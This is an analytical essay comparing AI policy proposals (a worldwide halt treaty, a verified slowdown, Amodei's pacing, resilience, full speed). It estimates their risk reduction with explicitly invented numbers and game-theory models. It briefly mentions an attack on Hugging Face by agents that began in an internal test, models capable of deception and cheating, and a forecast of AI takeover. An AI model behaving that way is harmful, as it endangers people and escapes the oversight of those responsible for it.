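Before the *Challenger* disaster, shuttles had returned safely with damaged seals in their boosters, and managers came to accept the damage because nothing worse had happened. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, but taking that as proof that the next swarm will be harmless would be a similar mistake. Shuttle engineers, however, had damaged seals to examine and knew roughly how cold weather affected them. AI researchers have no comparable way to calculate how a fault in today's AI would develop in a superintelligence.

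## Listing the policies that could be chosen

The managers who launched *Challenger* could simply have waited for a warmer day, but people who fear superintelligence have no such obvious alternative to ask for. "Slow down" can mean a two-week pause at one company or a treaty backed by air strikes, and some people who take AI's dangers seriously would not slow its development at all.

To compare these proposals, a reader needs to know what each would forbid, who would enforce it, how outsiders would check compliance, when it would end and what future its advocates expect. Advocates often don't state the future they expect, though differences over it explain much of the disagreement. A treaty written for a world where AI soon designs its own successors looks absurd to someone who expects AI to spread as slowly as electricity did.

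### A worldwide halt

MIRI's policy team has written the most detailed proposal for stopping. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty of fifteen articles with a commentary on each. The treaty would impose a pause until certain conditions hold, which the team thinks could take decades.

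The treaty limits how much computation anyone may use to train an AI, measured in floating-point operations, the individual arithmetic steps a chip performs.

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Inspectors must approve the run, and developers may use only listed methods |
| More than 10²⁴ | Banned, with possible exemptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
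| More than 10²³ of extra training on a model older than the treaty | Banned |

These limits are low. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train its V3 model, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴. People could keep using those models but could not improve them much. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but they limit computation because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

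They then chose a limit on chips to match. Any group of AI chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to sit in a declared and monitored building. Under good conditions, 16 such chips perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ useful operations per second, so:

time to reach 10²² operations = 10²² ÷ (1.6 × 10¹⁶ per second) ≈ 630,000 seconds, or about a week

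Reaching 10²⁴ would take a hundred times as long, about two years. A hobbyist could therefore reach the lower limit unobserved, but reaching the upper one would be impractical.

Limits on chips alone would not work for long, because better methods keep reducing the computation needed to reach a given level of ability. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that this amount falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take less than 10²² in a little over four years, and anyone with 16 chips could then train it in a week without asking permission.

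The treaty therefore restricts research as well. It covers work on better training methods for general-purpose AI, on more efficient AI chips, and on ways to spread training across many small sites. If the treaty's officials prohibit a line of research outright, nobody may fund, teach or publish it. Scientists could still build narrow systems for drug discovery or climate modelling. Scher and colleagues accept that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they see no other way to stop progress.

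The United States and China would run the agreement through a council that acts only when both agree. Inspectors from both countries would have to approve each medium-sized training run in person. Every country would have 120 days to gather its larger chip clusters into declared facilities and register them. Inspectors could then use cameras and power readings to check what the chips were doing, and restrict the connections between chips, since training needs much faster connections than running a finished model does.

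To find hidden projects, the treaty relies on national intelligence agencies, interviews with researchers and asylum for whistleblowers. The council could demand entry to a suspicious site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year in any one country.

If someone broke the rules, sanctions and other diplomatic pressure would normally come first. As a last resort, a member could sabotage or bomb the computers involved, even in a country that had never signed. A member could leave with twelve months' notice, but it would have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters, and it would remain a possible target afterwards.

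The treaty has no expiry date. Its authors suggest lifting the restrictions once alignment researchers have a years-long record of success and agree on which methods work. They would also want strong controls on misuse and a single, cautious development project under international monitoring. They think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might also be too short, and they prefer an agreement that leaders can end early to one that runs out too soon.

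Scher and colleagues expect that, without a treaty, companies will reach superintelligence before anyone knows how to align it. They estimate that the United States could gain only about six months by stopping alone, because a Chinese company would catch up. If both countries stopped but let everyone else continue, they might gain a couple of years. Scher and colleagues admit that no government is ready to sign, so they sketch a six-stage path that begins with joint declarations and shared information.

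Scher and colleagues thought the treaty would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it in late 2025, and they wanted it in force before AI could automate AI research. Once AI can do that, they write, governments must control how people run models as well as how they train them, which requires more intrusive monitoring. METR has since found that AI is already speeding up research at Anthropic, so someone who supports the halt in December 2026 may have to support a stricter treaty than the one Scher and colleagues drafted.

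### A verified slowdown until 2040

*AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, also proposes an agreement between the same two governments, but one that lets AI keep improving. Daniel Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, was a forecast, whereas the new one recommends what governments should do. The group considers the plan plausible enough to aim for.

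In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040 by regulating the largest computing clusters and holding back improvements in AI methods. Most of the remaining progress comes from adding computing power, which inspectors can measure more easily than new methods. In the wider debate, this policy counts as pacing under a treaty.

The delay is meant to let alignment research move ahead of capabilities research. Under the plan, the agreement may eventually break down and the race resume, so what researchers achieve before then matters a great deal. MIRI's treaty, by contrast, is designed to hold until alignment is solved, however long that takes.

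The two plans also differ on secrecy. MIRI would forbid researchers from publishing the most dangerous ideas, while Plan A would require companies to make their ideas fully public. Kokotajlo defends openness by arguing that limits on speech would make it harder for outsiders to judge whether a system is safe.

Critics of controls on giant computing clusters fear that somebody will publish a method efficient enough to create superintelligence on modest hardware, which would leave the controls of little use. But secrecy has a similar weakness, because if only the US and Chinese governments knew of such a method, each could run it in a hidden facility and the other might never find out. Both objections are valid, and either plan would be hard to maintain after a sudden breakthrough in methods.

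Some readers of the scenario would reverse its priorities by heavily restricting the supply of computing power and letting methods improve. They think this could gain 15 to 30 years in many possible futures. The authors also outline several alternatives in less detail, including Plan S, a much longer stop whose supporters hope to gain more than 25 years. The authors consider Plan S a serious proposal that might be better than Plan A.

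Those who favour a very long delay have to explain how people would use it. One suggestion is to make people more intelligent, through genetics or brain implants, so that they can solve alignment or find a way to do without superintelligence. One *AI 2040* author doubts this. He thinks a large improvement across the whole population is very unlikely within 60 years, and that a few brilliant people might build superintelligence faster. He has more hope for better public understanding of the dangers and for monitoring that protects privacy.

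### Pacing, starting with American companies

Both treaties need China from the start, whereas the three-step plan that Amodei published in September begins with his own company and leaves China until last. In the first step, outside evaluators work inside each frontier company, meaning one that builds the most capable models, with the same access as an employee. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments and report incidents, much as some bank supervisors work inside banks. In the second step, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Governments would have to help, because some forms of coordination between competitors are legally difficult. In the third step, democracies seek agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

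The September essay left the enforcer of these limits vague. Karpf pointed out at the time that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow. In November, Amodei gave a clearer answer when he outlined a federal law. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a two-part newsletter commentary, explains its five elements:

- companies assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using one internally, as well as before releasing it;
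- government agencies or licensed testers examine models for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and the government can block a release or a training run;
- evaluators work inside the companies;
- companies wait before using a significantly more capable model to help build the next one;
- an agency blocks models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security.

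For the last of these, Amodei had also considered limiting the computing power that companies spend on capabilities research. He now prefers capability levels because they reward a company for making its models safer. Parekh notes that the power to block training comes close to requiring a licence to train, and thinks it deserved more attention than it received.

The waiting period received most of the attention. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic has adopted only 14, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). During the wait, the company may use the new model for safety and security work but not for research that makes later models more capable. Suppose a company finishes a new frontier model every 120 days. A 90-day wait would keep each model out of capabilities research for three quarters of its time as the company's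 best, while a 14-day wait would do so for about an eighth. Researchers could keep using the previous model during the wait, so even the longer wait would slow progress without stopping it.

Anthropic has taken other steps without waiting for a law. It has postponed the first and largest stage of training its next model from November to January at the earliest. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that more than 100 technical staff are moving to safety and security work, joining dozens who moved earlier. The company is also holding back general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. According to Parekh, Amodei calls these steps experiments, so they are not permanent commitments.

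Pacing has no overall end point, and each delay ends when the waiting period runs out or when the model's safeguards catch up with its abilities. Amodei expects AI to keep improving and thinks that "with the right choices" developers can make its risks very small. He also expects carefully built AI to be among the best defences against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously.

Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable. He does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, expects great benefits from the technology, and believes that people can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever ceased to believe that. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Amodei asserts this belief more than he argues for it. Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's standard of safety "woefully inadequate", so he sees little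 gain in persuading other companies to match it.

OpenAI published a looser version of pacing on the same day. Sam Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, with each increase depending on proven safeguards. They disclosed that OpenAI had paused training its most capable models in September. But as Parekh points out, they proposed no waiting period and gave the government no role in enforcing the limits. Unlike the other company, OpenAI did not ask for a law that could stop it.

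The heads of leading AI companies have also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which recommends steps similar to embedded evaluators across the industry. Congress has not turned Amodei's principles into law. He supports three bills aimed at restraining China (MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security). Senate Democrats are preparing a broader AI bill for the Congress that meets in January, but the president would still have to sign it. Amodei wants any federal law to let states pass stricter rules in most areas, and to keep companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness even if they followed the law.

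### Resilience without limits on development

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor see less need to control how quickly AI becomes more capable. They think estimates of extinction risk are too unreliable to guide policy. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed the world, but over decades and under human direction.

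Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing better AI methods, building useful products, and slowly reorganising hospitals, offices and laws around those products. Factory owners gained little from electricity until they had redesigned their buildings and the way people worked in them, which took decades. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to meet similar delays, especially where mistakes are dangerous and regulators are cautious.

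In a guide to the essay, published that September, they restated its central claim that AI brings benefits and risks when people deploy it, not when developers create it. They argued that individuals, companies and governments therefore have many chances to shape the results, and less reason to worry about the speed of development itself.

Their policy is resilience, which means preparing to limit damage and recover from it without predicting exactly what will go wrong. Governments would fund research on AI's risks, require companies to report incidents and protect whistleblowers. They would also strengthen defences outside AI systems. For example, an email provider can block a fraudulent message whether a person or a chatbot wrote it, and programmers can use AI to find faults in their software before attackers do. Companies that deploy AI would control it with familiar security methods,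 such as giving each system access only to what it needs and cutting it off automatically when it misbehaves.

These policies would regulate the use of AI without capping the training of models. Existing agencies would enforce the rules in their own fields, such as medicine or transport, and would check compliance through audits and incident reports. The work would continue for as long as societies use AI, because they have to maintain their defences.

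Narayanan and Kapoor oppose restricting powerful AI to a few trusted organisations. They think such restrictions will become harder to enforce as training gets cheaper. They also fear that if everyone depends on a handful of models, one flaw could cause failures everywhere at once. They regard catastrophic misalignment as the most speculative of the risks they discuss. They expect people to remain in charge, with more and more jobs consisting of directing and supervising AI.

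Scher and colleagues reply that good defences are not always possible. Some technologies favour the attacker, and biological weapons may be among them. Even where defenders would eventually win, attackers may get the new tools first.

The attack on Hugging Face is also some evidence against the idea that risks arise only at deployment, because it began in an internal test. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that giving thousands of agents a route to the internet is a form of deployment. If so, some of the controls they recommend would have to apply inside the laboratories, before a company sells anything.

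Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor agree with their opponents more than their essay "AI as Normal Technology" suggests. In November 2025 they published a joint article with members of the AI Futures Project in the magazine *Asterisk*. Both sides accepted that nobody has solved alignment, that AI should not control critical systems, and that companies should be more open. They also agreed that a secret burst of recursive self-improvement would be bad and that governments should watch for it. Both accepted that AI able to fully replace people at mental work would not be a normal technology if it arrived in the next few years. Much of their dispute over policy therefore comes from their different forecasts.

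### Full speed with voluntary safeguards

Narayanan and Kapoor would add public defences and leave development alone. Other opponents of limits want development to go faster. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made the best-known case for this in *Why AI Will Save the World* (June 2023). He argued that large companies and start-ups should be free to build AI as quickly and aggressively as they can, and that governments should not restrict open-source AI, which anyone can download and modify.

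Andreessen thinks the fear of extinction rests on a basic mistake. He argues that living things have drives because they evolved in a struggle to survive, while AI is mathematics and code that people own and control, so it has no reason to want them dead. He accepts that criminals will misuse AI, but says that most of what they might do is already illegal and that police and security companies can use AI to stop them.

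He also distrusts the people who ask for regulation. He thinks sincere campaigners frighten governments into writing rules, and that large companies then use those rules to keep out smaller competitors. Above all, he expects enormous benefits from AI, including faster science, a patient tutor for every child and higher wages. He considers Chinese dominance of AI the greatest danger and wants the United States to win the race outright.

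The Trump administration adopted a similar goal in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. The plan directed agencies to remove rules that hold AI back, but it also included some safety work, calling for government testing of frontier models for threats to national security and for research on how to understand and control AI. The president later signed an order to curtail state AI laws, though Parekh notes that the states carried on regardless. When Amodei called for pacing in September, Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, was the notable dissenter among the heads of large technology companies, according to Parekh.

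Under this policy, companies set their own limits. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish the levels of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those levels. Outsiders learn whether a company has kept such promises mostly from what it chooses to publish, though the White House accord could change this if companies give evaluators access. The courts and existing regulators deal with any resulting harm. The policy has no end date, and a company can weaken its promises whenever it likes.

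Supporters of full speed expect people to stay in control of AI as they have of other machines, and they expect competition to produce safer products because customers want them. Of the five options, full speed is the closest to the baseline, but the baseline already includes some restraint. California has a law on frontier AI, New York has passed a similar one, and Anthropic is slowing itself down. A supporter of full speed who wants the federal government to strike down those state laws is therefore also asking for a change.

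### Comparing each policy with a fair version of its rivals

Many people compare the best version of their own policy with the worst version of a rival policy. Amodei's first reason for rejecting a pause is that authoritarian states must not build AI first. This is a serious objection to the United States stopping alone, but MIRI's treaty would also bind China and authorise its members to stop any country that refused. Amodei could argue that China would never sign, or would sign and cheat. He would need separate evidence for those claims, and global coordination, the final step of his own plan, would face some of the same difficulties.

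Scher and colleagues sometimes do the same thing in reverse. They justify the treaty's disadvantages by saying that racing towards superintelligence would be even more dangerous. For example, they acknowledge that a government could abuse the treaty's powers to track chips and researchers, but reply that the present course could leave a superintelligence under the control of perhaps one to ten people. This doesn't show that the treaty is better than pacing, Plan A or resilience, since none of these is a race to superintelligence. Elsewhere they answer the case for shorter pauses and for better defences, and those passages are more useful to someone choosing between policies. Andreessen also makes a selective comparison when he contrasts the benefits of free development with regulation that large companies have already captured.

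An example with invented numbers shows how this misleads. Suppose the risk of extinction is 30% under the baseline, and a legislator is considering a treaty and a pacing law. A failed treaty does some harm, because secret projects take fewer precautions.

| Policy | Risk if it works | Risk if it fails | Chance that it works | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | 5% | 35% | 40% | 23% |
| Pacing law | 12% | 30% | 70% | about 17% |

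A supporter of the treaty can compare the 5% risk if the treaty works with the 30% risk if pacing fails. A supporter of pacing can compare the 12% risk if pacing works with the 35% risk if the treaty fails. Both comparisons use the table's figures accurately but leave out the chance that the supporter's own policy fails. Pacing has the lower overall risk, but if the treaty, like pacing, had a 70% chance of working, its overall risk would fall to 14% and it would be the better choice. The two supporters should therefore argue about how likely each policy is to work.

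Comparing a policy with no policy at all is less obviously unfair, but it can be just as misleading. Both policies in the example improve on the 30% baseline, so a legislator who asks only whether a bill is better than nothing would vote for whichever came up first, even if it was the worse of the two.

The assumptions about the world also have to stay the same from one policy to the next. Anyone who assumes China would let foreign inspectors into its data centres should ask what pacing could achieve under the same assumption. Someone who expects Congress to write clumsy rules should expect clumsiness in a treaty, a pacing law and a resilience programme.

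The table below sets out each policy as its own supporters intend it to work.

| Policy | What it forbids | Who enforces it | How outsiders check | When it ends | Future its supporters expect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's treaty | Large training runs and research towards superintelligence | The United States and China, with force as a last resort | Chip registers, inspectors, intelligence agencies, whistleblowers | When alignment is solved and other dangers are under control | Without a halt, misaligned superintelligence probably kills everyone |
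| *AI 2040: Plan A* | Progress faster than the agreed pace | The United States and China | Oversight of large clusters and public disclosure of ideas | Superintelligence arrives in 2040, unless the agreement breaks down first | Without a slowdown, superintelligence arrives around 2030 |
| Amodei's pacing | Training or releasing models whose safeguards lag behind their abilities, and using new models at once to build the next | A federal agency; for now, each company | Evaluators inside companies, government or licensed testers | No overall end; each delay ends separately | AI improves quickly, and careful companies can make the risk very small |
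| Resilience | Dangerous uses, but not development | Existing regulators and courts | Audits and incident reports | Never | AI spreads over decades and people stay in charge |
| Full speed | Nothing beyond existing law | Companies, courts and existing regulators | Mostly companies' own reports | Never | AI remains a tool, and the United States leads the world in it |

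## Estimating how much risk each policy removes

An estimate of a policy's risk reduction has to allow for the chance that the policy fails:

risk under the policy = (chance it works × risk if it works) + (chance it fails × risk if it fails)

risk reduction = baseline risk − risk under the policy

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the baseline risk of extinction is 20%. A five-year treaty would cut it to 5% if the treaty held and raise it to 25% if the treaty broke. If the treaty has a 40% chance of holding, the overall risk is 0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 25%, or 17%, so the treaty removes 3 percentage points. With a 50% chance, the risk is 15% and the treaty removes 5 points. If the chance is below 25%, the treaty makes extinction more likely. An advocate who mentions only the fall from 20% to 5% is claiming a 15-point reduction, which is five times the expected reduction if the chance of holding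 is 40%.

A policy can remove less risk even when the baseline risk is higher. People often expect catastrophe because they think alignment is extremely hard, and if it is, five more years of research may not achieve much. Suppose the baseline is 60%, and the treaty would cut the risk to 50% if it held but raise it to 65% if it broke. If the treaty has a 40% chance of holding, it lowers the overall risk by only 1 percentage point.

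In the original example, the 5% depends on how much time the treaty gains and what researchers do with it. The 40% depends on whether governments keep their promises, and the 25% on what developers do once the treaty collapses. Real treaties can also partly succeed, since one that broke after four years would still have gained most of the intended time.

### How much delay a measure buys

The AI Futures Project has estimated how long Amodei's proposals would delay dangerous AI. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives the median results for the waiting period, during which a company may not use a new model to improve later ones. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the project's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence itself.

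| Measure | What it delays | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait of 60 to 90 days | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
| Wait of 60 to 90 days | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months | Lifland |
| Wait of 60 days | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| Wait of 14 days | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
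| Wait of 14 days | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| Wait of 14 days | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| Six-week postponement of one training run | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days | Lifland |

The delays are short because researchers would keep using their previous best model, which is only slightly weaker. Gould and Bostock conclude that Amodei's proposals would not gain the "extra year or two" in which he hopes to reduce the risk greatly.

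These estimates could be too high or too low. Lifland generously assumes that the wait begins in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement. Amodei's version covers only models with significantly greater capabilities, so a company might use a series of small improvements immediately. But Amodei would let a government agency lengthen the wait substantially. Lifland stresses that the medians come from wide ranges of possible results. Both sets of figures come from one model, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

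Anthropic's six-week postponement looks trivial in the table, although Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates its effect. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the postponement "very substantial", because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Amodei is describing how far it sets Anthropic back in the race, while Lifland is estimating how much it delays dangerous AI. The postponement could also reduce the risk without delaying dangerous AI, since Anthropic wants the time mainly to guard its model against theft and improve its alignment.

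The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström is more critical of the 14-day wait. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he compares the offer to slowing a car from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Slowing down would help only if the driver used the extra time to find the edge.

### What the extra time is worth

A year of delay is more useful if researchers have informative models to study. That is why Amodei favours slowing down now but not in 2023, when models were not yet capable of significant deception, cheating or cyberattacks. He calls the models of 2026 "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into what makes AI safe or unsafe.

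The same reasoning might suggest waiting even longer before pausing. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who helped start the debate about superintelligence, expects safety research to go fastest once developers have the dangerous system but have not yet released it. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) assumes for his calculations a few weeks or months of very rapid progress, about a year of fast progress, several slower years, and then a long period in which little improves. These stages are plausible because researchers could finally test their methods on the system itself.

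He adds that time also lets researchers learn how dangerous a system is. In his model, a system with a 10% chance of causing catastrophe passes a safety test 90% of the time, and one with a 20% chance passes 80% of the time. With such tests, researchers would identify a very dangerous system fairly quickly but could hardly distinguish between these two.

A plan to pause at the last moment works only if developers recognise that moment and are able to stop. The attack on Hugging Face showed that even an unreleased system can do harm. The last moment to pause may also be close. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, now thinks an AI takeover could happen within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better. Anyone who agrees with Christiano has little reason to wait for a better time to stop.

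Lifland disagrees with Amodei about the length of the delay. He does not think people will know with high confidence how to align a superintelligence within a year or two, even with AI helping with the research. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years. *AI 2040*, which he helped write, proposes delaying superintelligence until 2040.

The two may disagree less than they seem to, because Amodei says that a year or two could "greatly reduce" the risk and Lifland is asking what would make it very small. For illustration, suppose the risk starts at 20% and safety research halves it at a steady rate. If it halves every two and a half years, a five-year delay brings it down to the 5% in the treaty example:

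risk after the delay = 20% × ½^(years of delay ÷ 2.5)

| Delay | Risk if research halves it every 2.5 years | Risk if research halves it every 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 37 days | 19.4% | 19.9% |
| 126 days | 18.2% | 19.5% |
| 2 years | 11.5% | 17.4% |
| 5 years | 5.0% | 14.1% |
| 10 years | 1.3% | 10.0% |

At the faster rate, both men are right, because a two-year delay would remove more than 8 percentage points of risk, but getting the risk below 1% would take nearly 11 years. At the slower rate, even a treaty that held for five years would remove only about 6 points. Nobody has measured the true rate, and it probably isn't steady. If the easiest discoveries come first, as Bostrom expects, short delays would remove more risk than the table shows.

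### Whether an agreement would hold

A delay of many years would far exceed America's lead over China, so it would need Chinese cooperation. Critics often say cooperation is impossible because each government does better by racing, whatever the other does. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, use game theory to work out when this is false. Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to prohibit superintelligence.

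In their model, two states each choose once, either to race or to pause. Racing makes a state more likely to reach superintelligence first, but a state that wins by racing has a 15% chance of losing control of it, which would be a catastrophe for both. A state that wins after pausing never loses control. If its rival is pausing, a state does best to pause as well when

C ≥ (W ÷ r) × (1 − e^(−r ÷ σ)) × q − 1

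C is how bad a catastrophe would be, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1. W is the winner's advantage, from 0 if the loser does just as well to 1 if the loser gets nothing. The risk from racing is r, and q is the chance that the rival would win if both made the same choice. Finally, σ reflects uncertainty about the technology, and the larger it is, the less a head start or a sprint helps.

In an even race where the winner gets everything and σ is 0.1, a value from one of the paper's main examples, a state that races while its rival pauses raises its chance of winning from 50% to 82%. Under the formula, it should pause too if C is at least 1.6, meaning that a catastrophe is at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. If the rival is racing, a state that pauses cuts its own chance of winning to 18% and can still die from the rival's mistake, so pausing alone is worthwhile only if C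 is at least 8.9. Between these two values, each state would pause only if it trusted the other to pause.

Most people would say that human extinction is far more than 1.6 times as bad as winning is good, so the result seems encouraging. But it depends on several assumptions, and changing them one at a time within the same example shows how much each one matters:

- **The danger of racing.** A leader might put it at 2% instead of 15% but still expect racing to bring the same advantage. C would then have to be at least 18 for a mutual pause to last.
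- **The safety of pausing.** Roussel and colleagues assume that a pause removes all the risk. If a state that won after pausing still had a 5% chance of catastrophe, the threshold would rise from 1.6 to 2.7.
- **The size of the prize.** If the loser kept half the benefit, the threshold would fall from 1.6 to 0.3.
- **The gap between the rivals.** If one state would win 80% of the time when both made the same choice, its own threshold would fall almost to zero, but its rival's would rise to 3.1.

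The model's "pause" also differs from a halt, because one side still ends up with a superintelligence. It is closer to the slow, careful development in Plan A than to MIRI's treaty, which could deny everyone superintelligence for decades. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that, among other simplifications, they leave out the option of continuing development with more attention to safety. They expect this would sometimes be a state's best choice, which would count in favour of pacing.

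They conclude that a moratorium may be closer to serving states' interests than people commonly assume, because concern about losing control has been rising. Their evidence is mostly open letters, opinion polls, and the safety summits and institutes that governments set up in 2023 and 2024. This is evidence that people were worried, but not that any government would give up a lead. In September 2026 President Trump told reporters that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*. In the model's terms, he was saying that W is close to 1, the value that makes a mutual pause hardest to sustain.

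China also reacted badly to Amodei's September essay. A foreign ministry spokesperson warned against "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition", according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026). The state-backed Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook", according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026). Beijing had a reason for suspicion, because the essay also asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them, as Stan (2026) notes in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. If such controls widen America's lead, the game-theory model implies that they make China less willing to pause.

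Some of China's objections are to American leadership rather than to limits in general. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research group Omdia, said that China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies. But The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026) adds that Beijing had released its own updated framework on AI risks. In *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, Chen (2026) cites Chinese experts who argue that no winner could escape the dangers of AI. This shared danger makes a pause rational in Roussel and colleagues' model. Chen was writing in the Global Times, though, so the article may reveal more about the message Beijing wants to send than about which limits it would accept.

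Other objections apply to any slowdown, whoever proposes it. Gao Wen, who sits on China's national advisory committee on AI strategy, told a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December that "development is paramount" (Faisal, 2026, *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*). US House Speaker Mike Johnson similarly said that the United States would lose its edge over China under a moratorium (Qi, 2026, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*). Governments often sound unyielding before they negotiate, and Amodei mentions White House steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. But agreeing to a hotline is a much smaller concession for either country than letting inspectors into its data centres.

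No such treaty exists yet, so the expected benefit of campaigning for one also depends on the chance that governments will sign it. The 40% in the earlier example was the chance that a treaty would hold once signed. If the chance that governments sign is only 10% (also invented), and the risk stays at 20% if they don't, the expected risk reduction falls from 3 percentage points to 0.3.

Inspections could make a signed treaty more likely to hold. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) argue in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* that verification can make each country more confident that the other is keeping its commitments, and so expand what the two can agree on. Researchers from China and the West wrote the paper together, a small sign that the subject is open for discussion.

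Verification also reduces the expected gain from cheating. Suppose inspectors have a 50% chance of catching cheating early enough for the other state to resume the race on equal terms. In the even race described above, the threshold for a lasting mutual pause would then fall from 1.6 to about 0.4. Imperfect inspections can therefore be useful, although this estimate assumes that inspectors can enter the right buildings and recognise what they find.

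### How slowing down could raise the risk

Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. Some, such as a campaign that governments ignore or a law that achieves nothing, are reasons to doubt that a pause will happen or work. Others could make extinction more likely than if nobody had tried to slow down.

The best-known of these is an overhang. If chips and methods keep improving while companies are not allowed to build better models, those companies could make an enormous jump in capability when the pause ends. If the available computing power doubled every year, developers could use 32 times as much after a five-year pause, without having learned anything from the models they would have built in between. In the worst case, the pause might last until people could run a dangerous model on an ordinary computer, at which point nobody could control it.

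How serious an overhang is depends on what the policy restricts. MIRI's treaty would limit chips and research into better methods as well as training, so less overhang would build up. Under a waiting period, companies keep building new models, so there is hardly any. Governments could also lift the restrictions gradually if they were still cooperating at the end, so an overhang adds to the risk mainly if a treaty collapses suddenly.

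Trump and Johnson fear that the United States would lose its lead. The waiting periods in Lifland's estimates would cause a delay of a few months, which fits within a lead of 6 to 12 months, but a delay of several years would exceed it. So the measures America can most safely take alone gain the least time. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try hard to negotiate. If China were determined to race anyway, he would resume as slowly as America could without losing. But long negotiations could use up the lead that a slow resumption depends on.

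A lost lead would make extinction more likely if Chinese developers were less careful than American ones, or if a closer race made both sides hurry. Otherwise, it would mainly affect who controls the technology, which is a serious but separate issue.

A pause could also move development to less careful people. Bostrom suggests the work might go underground or to less cooperative countries. An exemption for national security could push it into military projects with less openness and perhaps weaker alignment work. But the biggest training runs need large data centres that are hard to hide, and a secret project would probably progress more slowly. Some of these projects would exist without a pause, so only the additional ones count against it.

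Someone who takes these dangers more seriously can change the numbers in the treaty example. If a broken treaty would raise the risk to 35% instead of 25%, the treaty would need at least a 50% chance of holding to avoid increasing the overall risk. If a broken treaty would only return the risk to 20%, any chance of holding would make the treaty worthwhile on extinction risk alone.

The most general argument for speed is in *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024). The paper considers a world in which each level of technology carries a certain danger for every year people spend at it, so the total risk depends on how long the dangerous levels last. With a hypothetical danger of 1% a year, the total risk over a dangerous period of 20 years is about 18%. If technology advances twice as fast, the period lasts 10 years and the risk is about 10%. Stopping partway through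 would be the worst choice, because the danger would continue every year until disaster came.

They give a second reason for optimism about growth. Richer people gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose by dying, so they should be willing to spend more on safety. Faster growth would bring that wealth sooner, and the prospect of a better future could justify stricter precautions even before it arrived.

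Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that speed lowers the total risk only if advanced technology eventually becomes safe, and that their simple model speeds up every technology equally, including those that protect people. In their counterexample, protection improves with the passage of time, regardless of how fast dangerous technology advances. Speeding up dangerous technology enough then reduces the chance of long-term survival from above zero to zero. People who want to slow AI believe the real world resembles this counterexample, because capabilities are advancing quickly and alignment research needs time.

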